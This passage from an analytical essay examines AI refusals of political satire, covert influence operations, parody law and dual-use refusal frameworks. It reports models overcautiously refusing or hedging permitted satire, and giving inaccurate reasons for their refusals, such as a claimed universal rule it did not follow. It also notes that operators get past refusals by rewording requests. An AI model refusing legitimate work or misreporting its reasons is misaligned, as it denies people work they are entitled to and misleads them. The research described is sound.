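More recent image tests also focus mostly on fakes. AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard asked three generators for photos of Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians and found that AI tools could easily make convincing ones. Refusing such requests would protect people from false accusations and barely limit satirists. Columbia University's Tow Center tested something closer to political expression by asking six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* describes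 the generators' restrictions as a patchwork.

*Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) examined the content of satire, not whether models refused to write it. It compared plain headlines with satirical ones written by three older models. Stereotypes appeared in 13.8 per cent of GPT-4's satirical headlines and 8.5 per cent of the plain ones. The toxicity scores are harder to interpret because the automated rater also marked over 80 per cent of the plain headlines as toxic.

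### A better test of satire

A good test would use Liu's method. Researchers would write one request for a joke and change only the leader, with an invented leader as a control. They would compare leaders of rival parties in the same country and leaders of different countries, and ask for the joke as a limerick, a comic strip and a realistic picture. Some versions would add a call to attend a protest, so that researchers could distinguish refusals to mock a leader from refusals to help mobilise people.

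Tests should also vary the language of their prompts, because an English-only test can miss most of a model's refusals. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which Google's Bard refused 90 per cent of Russian-language queries about Vladimir Putin but only 19 per cent of English ones.

The test should also vary who seems to be asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) randomly assigned a political identity to the user and found several models that looked centrist on average for different reasons. Some declined to answer anybody, while others answered only one political group. A test of satire could repeat the same request for a joke about Trump, presenting the user as a Republican, a Democrat and a Chinese exile like Wen.

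Counting refusals would miss cases where a model complies but spoils the joke. The five models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* volunteered caveats or opposing views in 27 to 42 per cent of replies when users asked for one side of an argument. A limerick about a king is little use to a satirist if it ends with a paragraph on his charitable work. Readers could rate how sharp each joke is without knowing which model wrote it.

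If a model refuses 2 per cent of requests for jokes about one leader and 4 per cent about another, researchers need about 1,100 requests per leader for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The Board planned 20 limericks per model for each country. That is enough to reveal a model that refuses nearly everything about Thailand, but too few to detect a mild preference between parties.

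### Caution or censorship

A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model is cautious or censoring. In Liu's experiment, the small open-weight models refused 22.2 per cent of requests about foreign democracies and the Chinese models refused 24.0 per cent. Anyone who tested only those requests would have judged the two groups about equally cautious, because the difference appeared only with requests about China.

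Even a clear difference between countries has a possible innocent explanation, which is caution about the user's risk of imprisonment. The Oversight Board asked models whether there were good reasons to join protests against various authorities. For restrictive countries, 232 answers said there were none, and the reasoning mentioned risk in 57 per cent of them. For permissive countries, it did so in 12 per cent of 145 such answers.

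The reasons that models give for refusing are unreliable. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, it wrote that the same rule covered every political figure in every country. But it had written all five flyers requested against Trump and all five against King Charles.

In the summer of 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues found that models gave doubtful reasons for some refusals (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). Every two weeks they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and the models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent of them. In the first run, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 103 of its 166 refusals, although it repeated longer pages. When the researchers shortened the pages, some replies still cited length. Others cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence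 allows copying.

Repeating the audit showed that GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, a change that a single test would have missed and that OpenAI did not announce. Dai and colleagues suggest a link with concern at the time about the war in Gaza, but the timing alone doesn't establish one.

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish censorship from safety. They sent seven models 3,600 prompts based on censored tweets and on questions that are sensitive in China. They then replaced each prompt with a bland question about whether the model could discuss the same topics. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37.4 to 7.0 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 32.5 to 0.9 per cent.

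That fall is hard to interpret. The paper's introduction treats a large fall as a sign of censorship, on the grounds that political framing must have caused the original refusals. The method section counts the refusals that remain as censorship. Llama 3.3 would show the most censorship by the first standard and the least by the second. Neither standard isolates the effect of politics, because the bland question also removes whatever was harmful in the original.

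Yadav and colleagues single out the small model Llama 3.1 8B as an active censor, with a remaining refusal rate of 26.7 per cent. That rate excludes irrelevant or garbled answers, which made up 87 per cent of the model's replies to the bland questions. With those answers included, the rate falls to 3.5 per cent.

Models can also censor without refusing to answer. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3 per cent were refusals, but the researchers also looked for answers that left out achievements or alleged crimes that most other models mentioned. Refusals and omissions both mainly concerned figures from the developer's own country. This method can detect a fluent biography of a dictator that omits his massacres if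 most other models mention them. It can't detect an omission that most models share, and the models tested date from 2024.

Liu's Chinese-language results show that a count of refusals can miss many evasive replies. The effect of organising was 29.2 points, about the same as in English, but the gap between China and foreign democracies was 42.4 points smaller than in English. This was partly because the models more often avoided requests without refusing them, for example by sending the user to an official complaints channel. Such replies made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting them as refusals widened the gap, but it was still smaller than in English.

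### Whether refusals stop covert operators

OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to refuse some political requests. *SpecEval* tested compliance in 2025 by having GPT-4.1 write 20 requests for each of 46 statements in the spec. Other models, and GPT-4.1 itself, then judged whether the answers complied. GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent overall according to the paper's introduction, but 74 per cent according to its results section. It scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, which suggests that it helped with some requests it should have declined. With only 20 requests per statement, the score for any one statement can easily be wrong by ten points, and OpenAI has since replaced the model several times.

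Even a perfect score on that statement wouldn't show that a model stops covert operations, because none of these audits included requests from known operators. Adding such requests would help only if operators worded them differently from honest users. In the earlier example of a million requests, a model that refused 34 per cent of satire requests regardless of who sent them would refuse 34 of the 100 covert ones and about 340,000 honest ones. The covert operators could also reword their refused requests, which Liu and colleagues found often worked.

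The pattern of refusals can even favour the propaganda operator. Chinese-developed models refused 24 per cent of requests about foreign democracies and 86 per cent of requests about China. At those rates, a contractor for a Chinese provincial government who wants to turn Americans against data centres would be less likely to be refused than a Chengdu resident with a complaint about the local electricity supply.

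## Effects on satirists and dissidents

When a model refuses to help a Chengdu resident complain about the electricity supply, the resident may give up without publishing the complaint. After honest speakers publish, a platform may still take their work down, or somebody may convince their audience that the speakers work for a foreign government.

That kind of accusation can hurt people who have never used an AI assistant. Their words usually stay online, so a count of refusals and removals would miss the harm. In the 2026 dispute over American data centres, such accusations did more visible damage than any refusal.

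### Speech that nobody produces

Nobody appears to have measured how often people abandon a cartoon after an AI assistant refuses to draw it. The nearest evidence concerns surveillance. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism lost readers after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying. The articles were legal and still available, but some readers probably didn't want to be seen reading about terrorism.

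A company that draws every requested cartoon and reviews suspicious accounts afterwards could have the same effect. In the earlier example of a million requests, reviewing the flagged accounts prevented 900 units of harm and did only about 200 units of harm to honest users, because most of them never noticed. But satirists who know about the reviews may stop asking. If one honest user in a thousand stopped, that would add about 1,000 units of harm, and the reviews would do more harm than good. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and people may fear a company's staff less than a spy agency.

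People who write in a second language have more to lose than most. An assistant gives them fluent English without involving a human translator, who would learn what they were writing. There is hardly any research on dissidents who use AI in this way, but *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports how seven AI-text detectors classified 91 essays from a Chinese forum for people preparing for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors attributed 61 per cent of these human-written essays to AI, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to about 12 per cent. Those detectors are old now, but a moderator who relied on one would have been more suspicious of Wen's own English than of English that ChatGPT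 had polished.

Other dissidents use AI to avoid arrest. After Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024, journalists there had two AI-generated presenters, El Pana and La Chama, read out their reports to hide the journalists' identities from the police. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, led the project. The project had hidden authors, a foreign organiser and coordinated publication, all of which investigators look for in a covert operation. Unlike a covert operation, it told viewers that the presenters were artificial and who was behind them. An assistant asked only to write a script for El Pana wouldn't have had this information.

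### A protest with a fake organiser

On 31 July 2018 Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts from Facebook and Instagram for misleading people about who ran them. One of the pages, Resisters, had created an event for a protest in Washington against a white nationalist rally. The administrators of five genuine pages, unaware that Resisters was fake, had joined as co-hosts and posted details of transport and meeting places. About 2,600 users had said they were interested and more than 600 had said they would attend when Facebook disabled the event.

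Activists in Washington objected that the protest was real and that they were organising it. They seem to have been right, although Facebook was also right about the page. If the event had stayed up, whoever ran Resisters could have kept sending instructions to hundreds of people. But Facebook could have warned the five genuine hosts first and given them a day to set up a replacement.

The deletion didn't stop the protest. On 12 August the rally's opponents turned up in large numbers and faced only a few dozen white nationalists. Nobody knows how many other opponents stayed at home because they had heard that a fake page was behind the protest.

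### Two "cells" in Utah

In April 2026 Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and star of the TV show *Shark Tank*, announced a data centre campus on 40,000 acres of Box Elder County, Utah. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), protesters at a public meeting on 4 May shouted "Shame!" and "Cowards!", and the county commissioners left the room and voted online to let the project proceed. O'Leary then claimed that more than 90 per cent of the protesters had been paid. Fortune (2026) noted that he offered no evidence and that local reporting disputed the claim.

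A week after the meeting, O'Leary told a Fox Business programme that his data scientists had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a left-leaning nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates. Both had posted criticism of the project, but neither was leading the opposition. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, a report by NPR, gives the Alliance's 2024 revenue as around $200,000, much the same as in the previous ten years. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the millions of dollars that O'Leary was said to have traced from the party.

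The Alliance responded with a satirical video that displayed a hammer and sickle while asking Utahns for donations. Anyone who took the video literally could have cited it as a confession.

Alliance for a Better Utah (2026) alleges in a defamation complaint against O'Leary and Fox News that O'Leary repeated the accusation in at least ten media appearances and called it "irrefutable fact". He held up a chart as proof several times, but the chart didn't mention China. His investigators seem to have relied on public tax filings, which didn't mention China either. Todd Weiler, a Republican state senator, asked on X why the Alliance was "being partially funded with Chinese money".

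On 25 June, after receiving a legal demand, O'Leary wrote that he had "no evidence" that China funded either organisation or the people he had named. Fox and Weiler both apologised. KPCW's *Utahns sue O’Leary, Fox News over ‘smear campaign’* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Finlayson, a founder of Elevate, as saying that after such an accusation "you don't just move on after an apology".

The complaint alleges lost income and threats, but no court has yet tested these claims. O'Leary's lawyer called the lawsuit a "cash grab" and said the organisations had used his remarks to raise money. KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* reports that another opponent of the project has since sued.

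The accusation didn't save the project. The president of the state senate, who had supported it, lost his primary in June, as did two of the commissioners. O'Leary halved the site to 20,000 acres, with only 10,000 available for development. The opposition was too large to discredit as a whole, but the accusation could much more easily hurt the people he named.

### The evidence for Chinese money

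Others made claims similar to O'Leary's. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of the opposition, and the fund manager Gavin Baker said on a popular technology podcast that the opposition was starting to look like a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. According to the Utah complaint, the Fox commentator Larry Kudlow said that "anybody for whatever reason who opposes data centers" was "actively promoting China". In the same broadcast he admitted that he had no evidence of Chinese infiltration.

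Many of these claims drew on a May report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. It blamed Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American left-wing groups with alleged Chinese backing. NPR found little direct evidence in the report, and several of the groups denied receiving Chinese money. As proof that state media were campaigning against American data centres, the institute cited their coverage of protests and rising energy costs. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* points out that American outlets had also covered both at length.

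The accusers' strongest evidence concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American citizen who lives in China and funds left-wing groups in the United States. A federal grand jury is investigating alleged wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering in his network, according to *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Singham has said that he doesn't work for the party. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) accepts that groups in this network have begun campaigning against data centres and, alongside many angry residents, have helped block them in one or two places.

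That deserves investigation. But a billionaire who sympathises with a government is different from a government that pays, and the Utah organisations had no known connection to either. Even where a Singham-funded group organised a protest, the residents who joined may have known nothing about the money, like the real activists who joined the Resisters event.

Industry groups offered weaker evidence. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reports that they catalogued critical posts from abroad but couldn't say how many came from China or its proxies. One post, by an account in Africa, described dry taps near a data centre in Georgia, which *The New York Times* had already reported. Repeating an American newspaper's story from abroad isn't deceptive. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", with 44,000 followers, is more suspicious because its owners are in Bangladesh.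 Graphika, the social media research company, thinks pages like this may exist only to make money.

Graphika found one network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. Otherwise, it saw no organised foreign operation in a year of tracking and concluded that Americans were leading the online conversation.

### Opposition at home

In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. According to Techstrong.it, Embold Research found that opposition among voters rose from just over half in December 2025 to 70 per cent by May. The December figure is more useful here because it predates all the posts that researchers later recovered from the main Chinese campaign, which date from January.

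Polls make foreign influence unnecessary as an explanation for people's opinions, but they don't rule it out, because they can't show why people hold those opinions. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign campaigns, told NPR that he couldn't rule out secret Chinese payments to influencers, but that China didn't need to make them when so many Americans already felt strongly.

### How OpenAI's report entered the argument

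OpenAI published its findings on "Data Center Bandwagon" on 10 June, a month after O'Leary's first accusation. It described the dispute over AI as "a legitimate debate" and found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. It also called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient" because OpenAI itself depends on data centres. But OpenAI also called the debate legitimate, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to discredit its critics.

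The report's caveats had less influence than its headline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called the report "a considerable boon" for Republicans who wanted to blame foreigners for the backlash. Some had begun doing so before the report appeared. According to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*, Representative Brett Guthrie had already written to the FBI and White House advisers that "Americans deserve to know who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign". This phrasing presupposed that there was a single campaign, that it was false and that somebody was funding it. President Trump, asked the same day whether he worried that China was funding the movement, said no.

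On the day OpenAI published, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator from Arkansas, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign attempts to manipulate opinion on data centres. He granted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs. An inquiry limited to covert foreign accounts would not threaten honest critics, but later requests went further. Nomani and Mizell (2026) report in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that two House committee chairmen urged the tax authorities in September to examine nonprofits. According to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026), witnesses told a congressional panel that China was working through groups inside the United States as well as bots and state media. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links* that on 3 December a congressman asked the Justice Department to look into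 Chinese links to a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland.

An investigation can hurt an innocent organisation long before reaching a conclusion. NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties* notes that such fights can be expensive for nonprofits even when the courts eventually side with them. A small group with $200,000 a year might reasonably decide to campaign on a different issue.

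### Two hundred accounts

In August X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reported that the posts included cartoons of data centre operators enriching themselves at the public's expense, but also that domestic opposition was "very real". It cited a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March. X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centres.

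Much of the evidence in X's disclosure was probably old. Linvill searched a store of data from suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. He concluded that this was the same campaign OpenAI had described in June, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

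X's announcement had 3.2 million views. Far more Americans therefore heard about the campaign from X, which exposed it, than saw its cartoons.

Exposing a failed operation can still be right, since it might succeed later. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, makes this point in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. But she complains that X left out the facts readers needed most, such as how many people saw the posts and what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. Politicians were already inflating the 200 accounts to 200,000. DiResta has an obvious interest in platforms sharing data with outside researchers again, but her questions are good ones, and X could have answered them in a sentence or two.

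Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had frozen data centre construction that month. In response to the theory, he said he had done so after listening to constituents, not because of China.

### Hamilton 68

DiResta compares the affair with how parts of the American left talked about "Russian bots" after 2016. One source was Hamilton 68, a website launched in August 2017 by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a Washington research group. It displayed the topics that about 600 Twitter accounts linked to Russian influence were promoting, but the group kept the list of accounts secret. Journalists used the site for stories about Russian bots promoting hashtags.

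Twitter's staff identified the accounts on the list. Yoel Roth, who later ran the company's safety team, described them in internal emails as "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Only 36 of the 644 accounts had been registered in Russia. The journalist Matt Taibbi published the emails in January 2023 and accused the Alliance's site of smearing ordinary people, many of them American conservatives. The Alliance replied that it had never claimed every account was Russian or automated. It said the list deliberately included real users who amplified Russian themes, and that journalists had ignored its explanations.

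Place of registration is a poor test, because a competent Russian operator would register elsewhere. The Alliance had also published its caveats, as it said it had. But its list put Russian state outlets in the same category as private citizens who happened to share their opinions, and readers were bound to confuse the two. Because the list was secret, a retired American on it couldn't find out, let alone object. OpenAI's June report was more careful about this. It described accounts that OpenAI had banned for their conduct and didn't extend the suspicion to people who agreed with them.

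### Parody that doesn't announce itself

American courts have mostly protected satire without requiring a label, though a label seems like a way to keep satire legal without letting it mislead anyone.

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would believe the ad, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that to win such damages, a public figure must show that the publication made a false statement of fact, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that jurors allowed to punish "outrageous" speech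 would punish opinions they disliked, and that political cartoons have always been outrageous.

O'Leary now relies on a similar argument. His lawyers say no "reasonable viewer" took his claims about China as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary argues no 'reasonable viewer' took his Chinese influence claims*). *Hustler*'s readers could tell the advertisement was a joke because it was absurd. But O'Leary made his claims on news programmes and said he had proof, and at least one state senator believed him.

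In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that imitated the police department of Parma, Ohio, with the slogan "We no crime". Unlike *Hustler*, which had printed a small disclaimer, he included none, and he deleted comments pointing out that the page was fake. The police arrested him, and he spent four days in jail. A jury later acquitted him. He sued, lost because the officers had legal immunity, and asked the Supreme Court to hear his case.

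*The Onion* supported him with a brief in October 2022, parts of which were themselves parody (it claimed a daily readership of 4.3 trillion). The serious argument ran as follows:

1. Parody works by imitating its target closely enough that readers are taken in for a moment.
2. The joke, and often the criticism, comes when they notice the exaggeration.
3. A notice at the top removes that moment, so it destroys the parody.
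4. The law should therefore ask whether a reasonable reader would see through the imitation, not whether it carries a label.

One objection is that people scroll quickly and often see a post without its context. A few people did call the Parma police about the page. The Court declined to hear Novak's case in February 2023, so it did not rule on the argument.

*The Onion*'s reasoning doesn't justify the contractor's deception in the comic strip example, because a parodist wants readers to see through the deception, while the contractor needs them to believe that the invented Ohio resident is real.

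### California and the European Union

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. California then passed a law against deceptive election content. The law allowed satire only if it carried a notice disclosing the manipulation, in letters at least as large as any other text on the screen. Kohls said the notice would have filled his whole picture.

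Kohls sued, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law in October 2024. In August 2025 Mendez struck it down for violating the First Amendment. He accepted that deceptive election content could do harm but thought California had less restrictive ways to deal with it, including answering false content with true content. The same month he struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. Both are trial court rulings and bind no other state.

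Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to disclose that a "deep fake" is artificial. The rule is looser for a deep fake in an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, which they need only disclose in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For a film, a line in the closing credits might be enough. The Act doesn't define "evidently", and *The Onion* would say that the best parody isn't evident at first.

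The electricity strip would need no label under this rule even if someone posted it in Europe. The Act defines a deep fake as content that would falsely appear authentic, which a four-panel comic would not. The campaigner would also be exempt as a private person. The contractor would have to disclose the use of AI in a realistic video, but the article on deep fakes doesn't require anyone to name a client.

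### What labels do

Satire labels can reduce confusion. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods*, Garrett and Poulsen (2019) showed 218 participants inaccurate political posts with various warnings. A notice that the publisher described itself as a source of humour reduced both belief in the post and willingness to share it, especially among those inclined to believe it. Warnings from fact-checkers and from other users had no detectable benefit. A second experiment gave similar results. The samples were small, and the researchers didn't ask whether participants still found the labelled jokes funny.

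AI labels have more mixed effects. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on misleading AI images with 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the claims, but labels that only identified the image as AI-generated did little to stop people from wanting to engage with the post. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinion by almost ten percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them did not significantly change that effect.

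Labels can also change how people read unlabelled content. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when fact-checkers' warnings appeared on some false headlines, people rated the other false headlines as more accurate than they did when no headlines had warnings. If satire labels work the same way, honest satirists who comply will make a hoaxer's unlabelled picture more believable.

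None of these experiments tested what readers most need to know about the electricity strip.

| Label | On the campaigner's strip | On the contractor's strip |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | True | True |
| "Satire" | True | True |
| "Paid for by a foreign government" | False | True, but the contractor would leave it off |

Only the third label distinguishes them. American law already requires agents of foreign governments to label their political material, as it did for the Canadian films in *Meese v. Keene*. A contractor hired to pose as an Ohioan has already decided to ignore that law. If every satirist had to name a sponsor or declare that there is none, the contractor would lie again, and nobody could check the declaration of the campaigner, who posts under a pen name to keep a job at the power company.

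## Ways to answer without knowing intent

An assistant therefore needs a way to respond that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. Biologists have dealt with a similar problem for longer than AI companies have.

### From mousepox to language models

In 2001 Australian scientists studying mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, engineered a strain that killed all their vaccinated and unvaccinated mice, and 60 per cent of mice with genetic resistance. *Dual-use decision making* recounts that the work might have helped control plagues of mice, but that someone might also have used it to modify a poxvirus that infects people. Later that year, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States and killed five.

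In 2004 the US National Research Council introduced the term "dual use dilemma" for useful life sciences research whose results others could misuse. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, earlier policies had tried to stop dangerous technologies and materials from spreading, for instance through export controls. Now the research itself was a concern, even though any harm would come from what other people did with it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, argue that the label never succeeded in marking out which research needed extra scrutiny. Most useful knowledge can be misused, so calling something dual-use doesn't settle what to do about it.

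In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language technology. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research work developed without harmful intent. In their 2022 survey of 48 people in the field, respondents often mentioned deliberate manipulation, such as disinformation, as a possible harm. Although 77 per cent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 31.8 per cent took no steps to prevent misuse. Some respondents limited access to their work, which can also keep out legitimate users.

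This definition fits the contractor's use of ChatGPT, a general tool that OpenAI didn't build for impersonating Ohioans. But it depends on the user's intent, which the assistant can't see. Kaffee and colleagues also exclude harm that those in power consider justified, such as legal penalties, and a government might well put its own covert campaigns in that category.

### Judging the content or checking the person

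Computer security has the same difficulty, because network defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different opening remarks. All three refused the request with an incriminating remark and carried out the other, so an attacker only needed to leave the remark out.

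Linder and colleagues propose ignoring stated intent. Their experts rated requests on five scales: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer would contain, how much it could help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Each organisation can then choose its own cut-offs. The ratings are partly guesswork, especially on the last scale, where the experts relied on experience from their own careers. An AI company could use its records instead.

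These scales are easy to adapt to cartoons, which they weren't designed for, by replacing help for defenders with value to honest speakers. The electricity strip takes little expertise, supplies a small part of a covert campaign, and is something many honest people want. A set of forty invented residents supplies much more of the campaign, and few honest people need one. An assistant can therefore use the scales to distinguish these two requests without guessing who sent them. The contractor's strip and the campaigner's strip would get the same rating.

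In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues instead that if content can't show whether a request is harmful, the company should verify who is asking, using evidence that is harder to fake than the user's own story. For example, a virologist might need confirmation from a research institution before getting advanced answers about viruses. Wybitul would require this only for high-risk subjects such as advanced bioengineering, not everyday requests, and concedes that it would reduce privacy and make access unequal.

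Extending such checks to political cartoons would be a mistake. The campaigner and Wen, the exiled cartoonist in Toronto, would have to give a company the legal names that their pen names were meant to hide. But the Social Research Center, the Russian front in Latin America, had real staff and might well have passed the checks as an institution.

*AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, recommends putting most defences where people use the output, for example through email scanners and the detection of fake accounts. An email that tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment may be an ordinary email about a deadline. The model that writes it doesn't have access to the attachment, so it could reliably refuse such requests only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later.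 A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but objects that the conclusion is too sweeping, since some safeguards work best inside the model.

### Where satire fits

Satire is a mild case of dual use. A detailed answer about a virus might give someone an ability that few people have, but any competent cartoonist could draw the electricity strip in an afternoon, and both satirists and propagandists worked for centuries without AI.

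An unpublished strip also harms nobody. To spread it, the contractor still needs accounts and followers, and a platform can intervene at that stage. An AI company that refuses to draw the strip acts when it knows least and when the contractor can most easily find a substitute.

AI increases how much one person can produce. A contractor can use it to generate forty complaints in fluent Japanese in a morning, which no cartoonist could supply. The caution that biologists apply to dangerous research therefore makes more sense for mass-produced fake people than for a single joke, however hostile.

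### One answer for everyone

Anthropic's constitution sets out a method for responding to a message that many people might send. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". In practice, the method has four steps:

1. Take the message together with its context, including any instructions from the business whose product Claude is running in.
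2. Imagine 1,000 people sending it, with all their plausible reasons.
3. Work out what each possible answer would do for the honest senders and what it would let the others do.
4. Give everyone the answer with the best overall result, in words that suit the whole crowd.

The constitution's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. If 1,000 people sent that question, most would probably be curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. Claude should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making such gases at home, because that wording changes who is likely to be asking and how much harm an answer could do.

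Some help is so dangerous that Claude should withhold it even if only one sender in a million would misuse it. Other tasks are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the harm they could do is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. This is the earlier rule about when refusing is worthwhile, stated in words. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider whether people could get the same help elsewhere, and whether the harm would come from Claude directly or from someone else's free choice. They include creativity and political freedom among the values at stake, and warn Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

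A crowd of 1,000 imaginary people is too small for judging the electricity strip. If one request in 10,000 comes from a covert operation, as in the earlier example, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the crowd contains no operator. A crowd of 10,000 would contain one on average, and a refusal would let down the other 9,999 people. Drawing the strip is clearly the better policy unless that one operator could do extraordinary harm with it.

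The main weakness is in the second step, because Claude has to guess who is in the crowd. Two sensible people could imagine different crowds, and a model might rely on stereotypes. Anthropic can see patterns across many conversations, and the constitution allows it to share what it learns through more specific guidelines. For example, Anthropic could tell Claude that operators are currently ordering fake comments about capacity auctions. Telling Claude that many operators write in Chinese would be much less useful.

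The method also affects how Claude declines. Since the person asking is probably honest, Claude can say so and avoid sounding accusatory.

### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply or to refuse, largely based on the intent a prompt implied. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this could go wrong. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details on how to set off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance when the request was worded technically, but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a new method, declined to give the figures even for the technical prompt, but named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

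The new method trains a model to make its answer safe instead of guessing what the user wants it for. The model first learns from examples to do one of three things: answer fully, answer in general terms, or decline and suggest an alternative. It then practises on further prompts, and an automatic grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s). The reward is the product of the two:

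**r = h × s**

Suppose a fully detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". A model should still refuse someone who announces a plan to blow up a building.

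Yuan and colleagues tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 answered safely more often than o3, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. Those models differ in many ways, so a controlled experiment is more informative. OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered something useful instead of flatly refusing.

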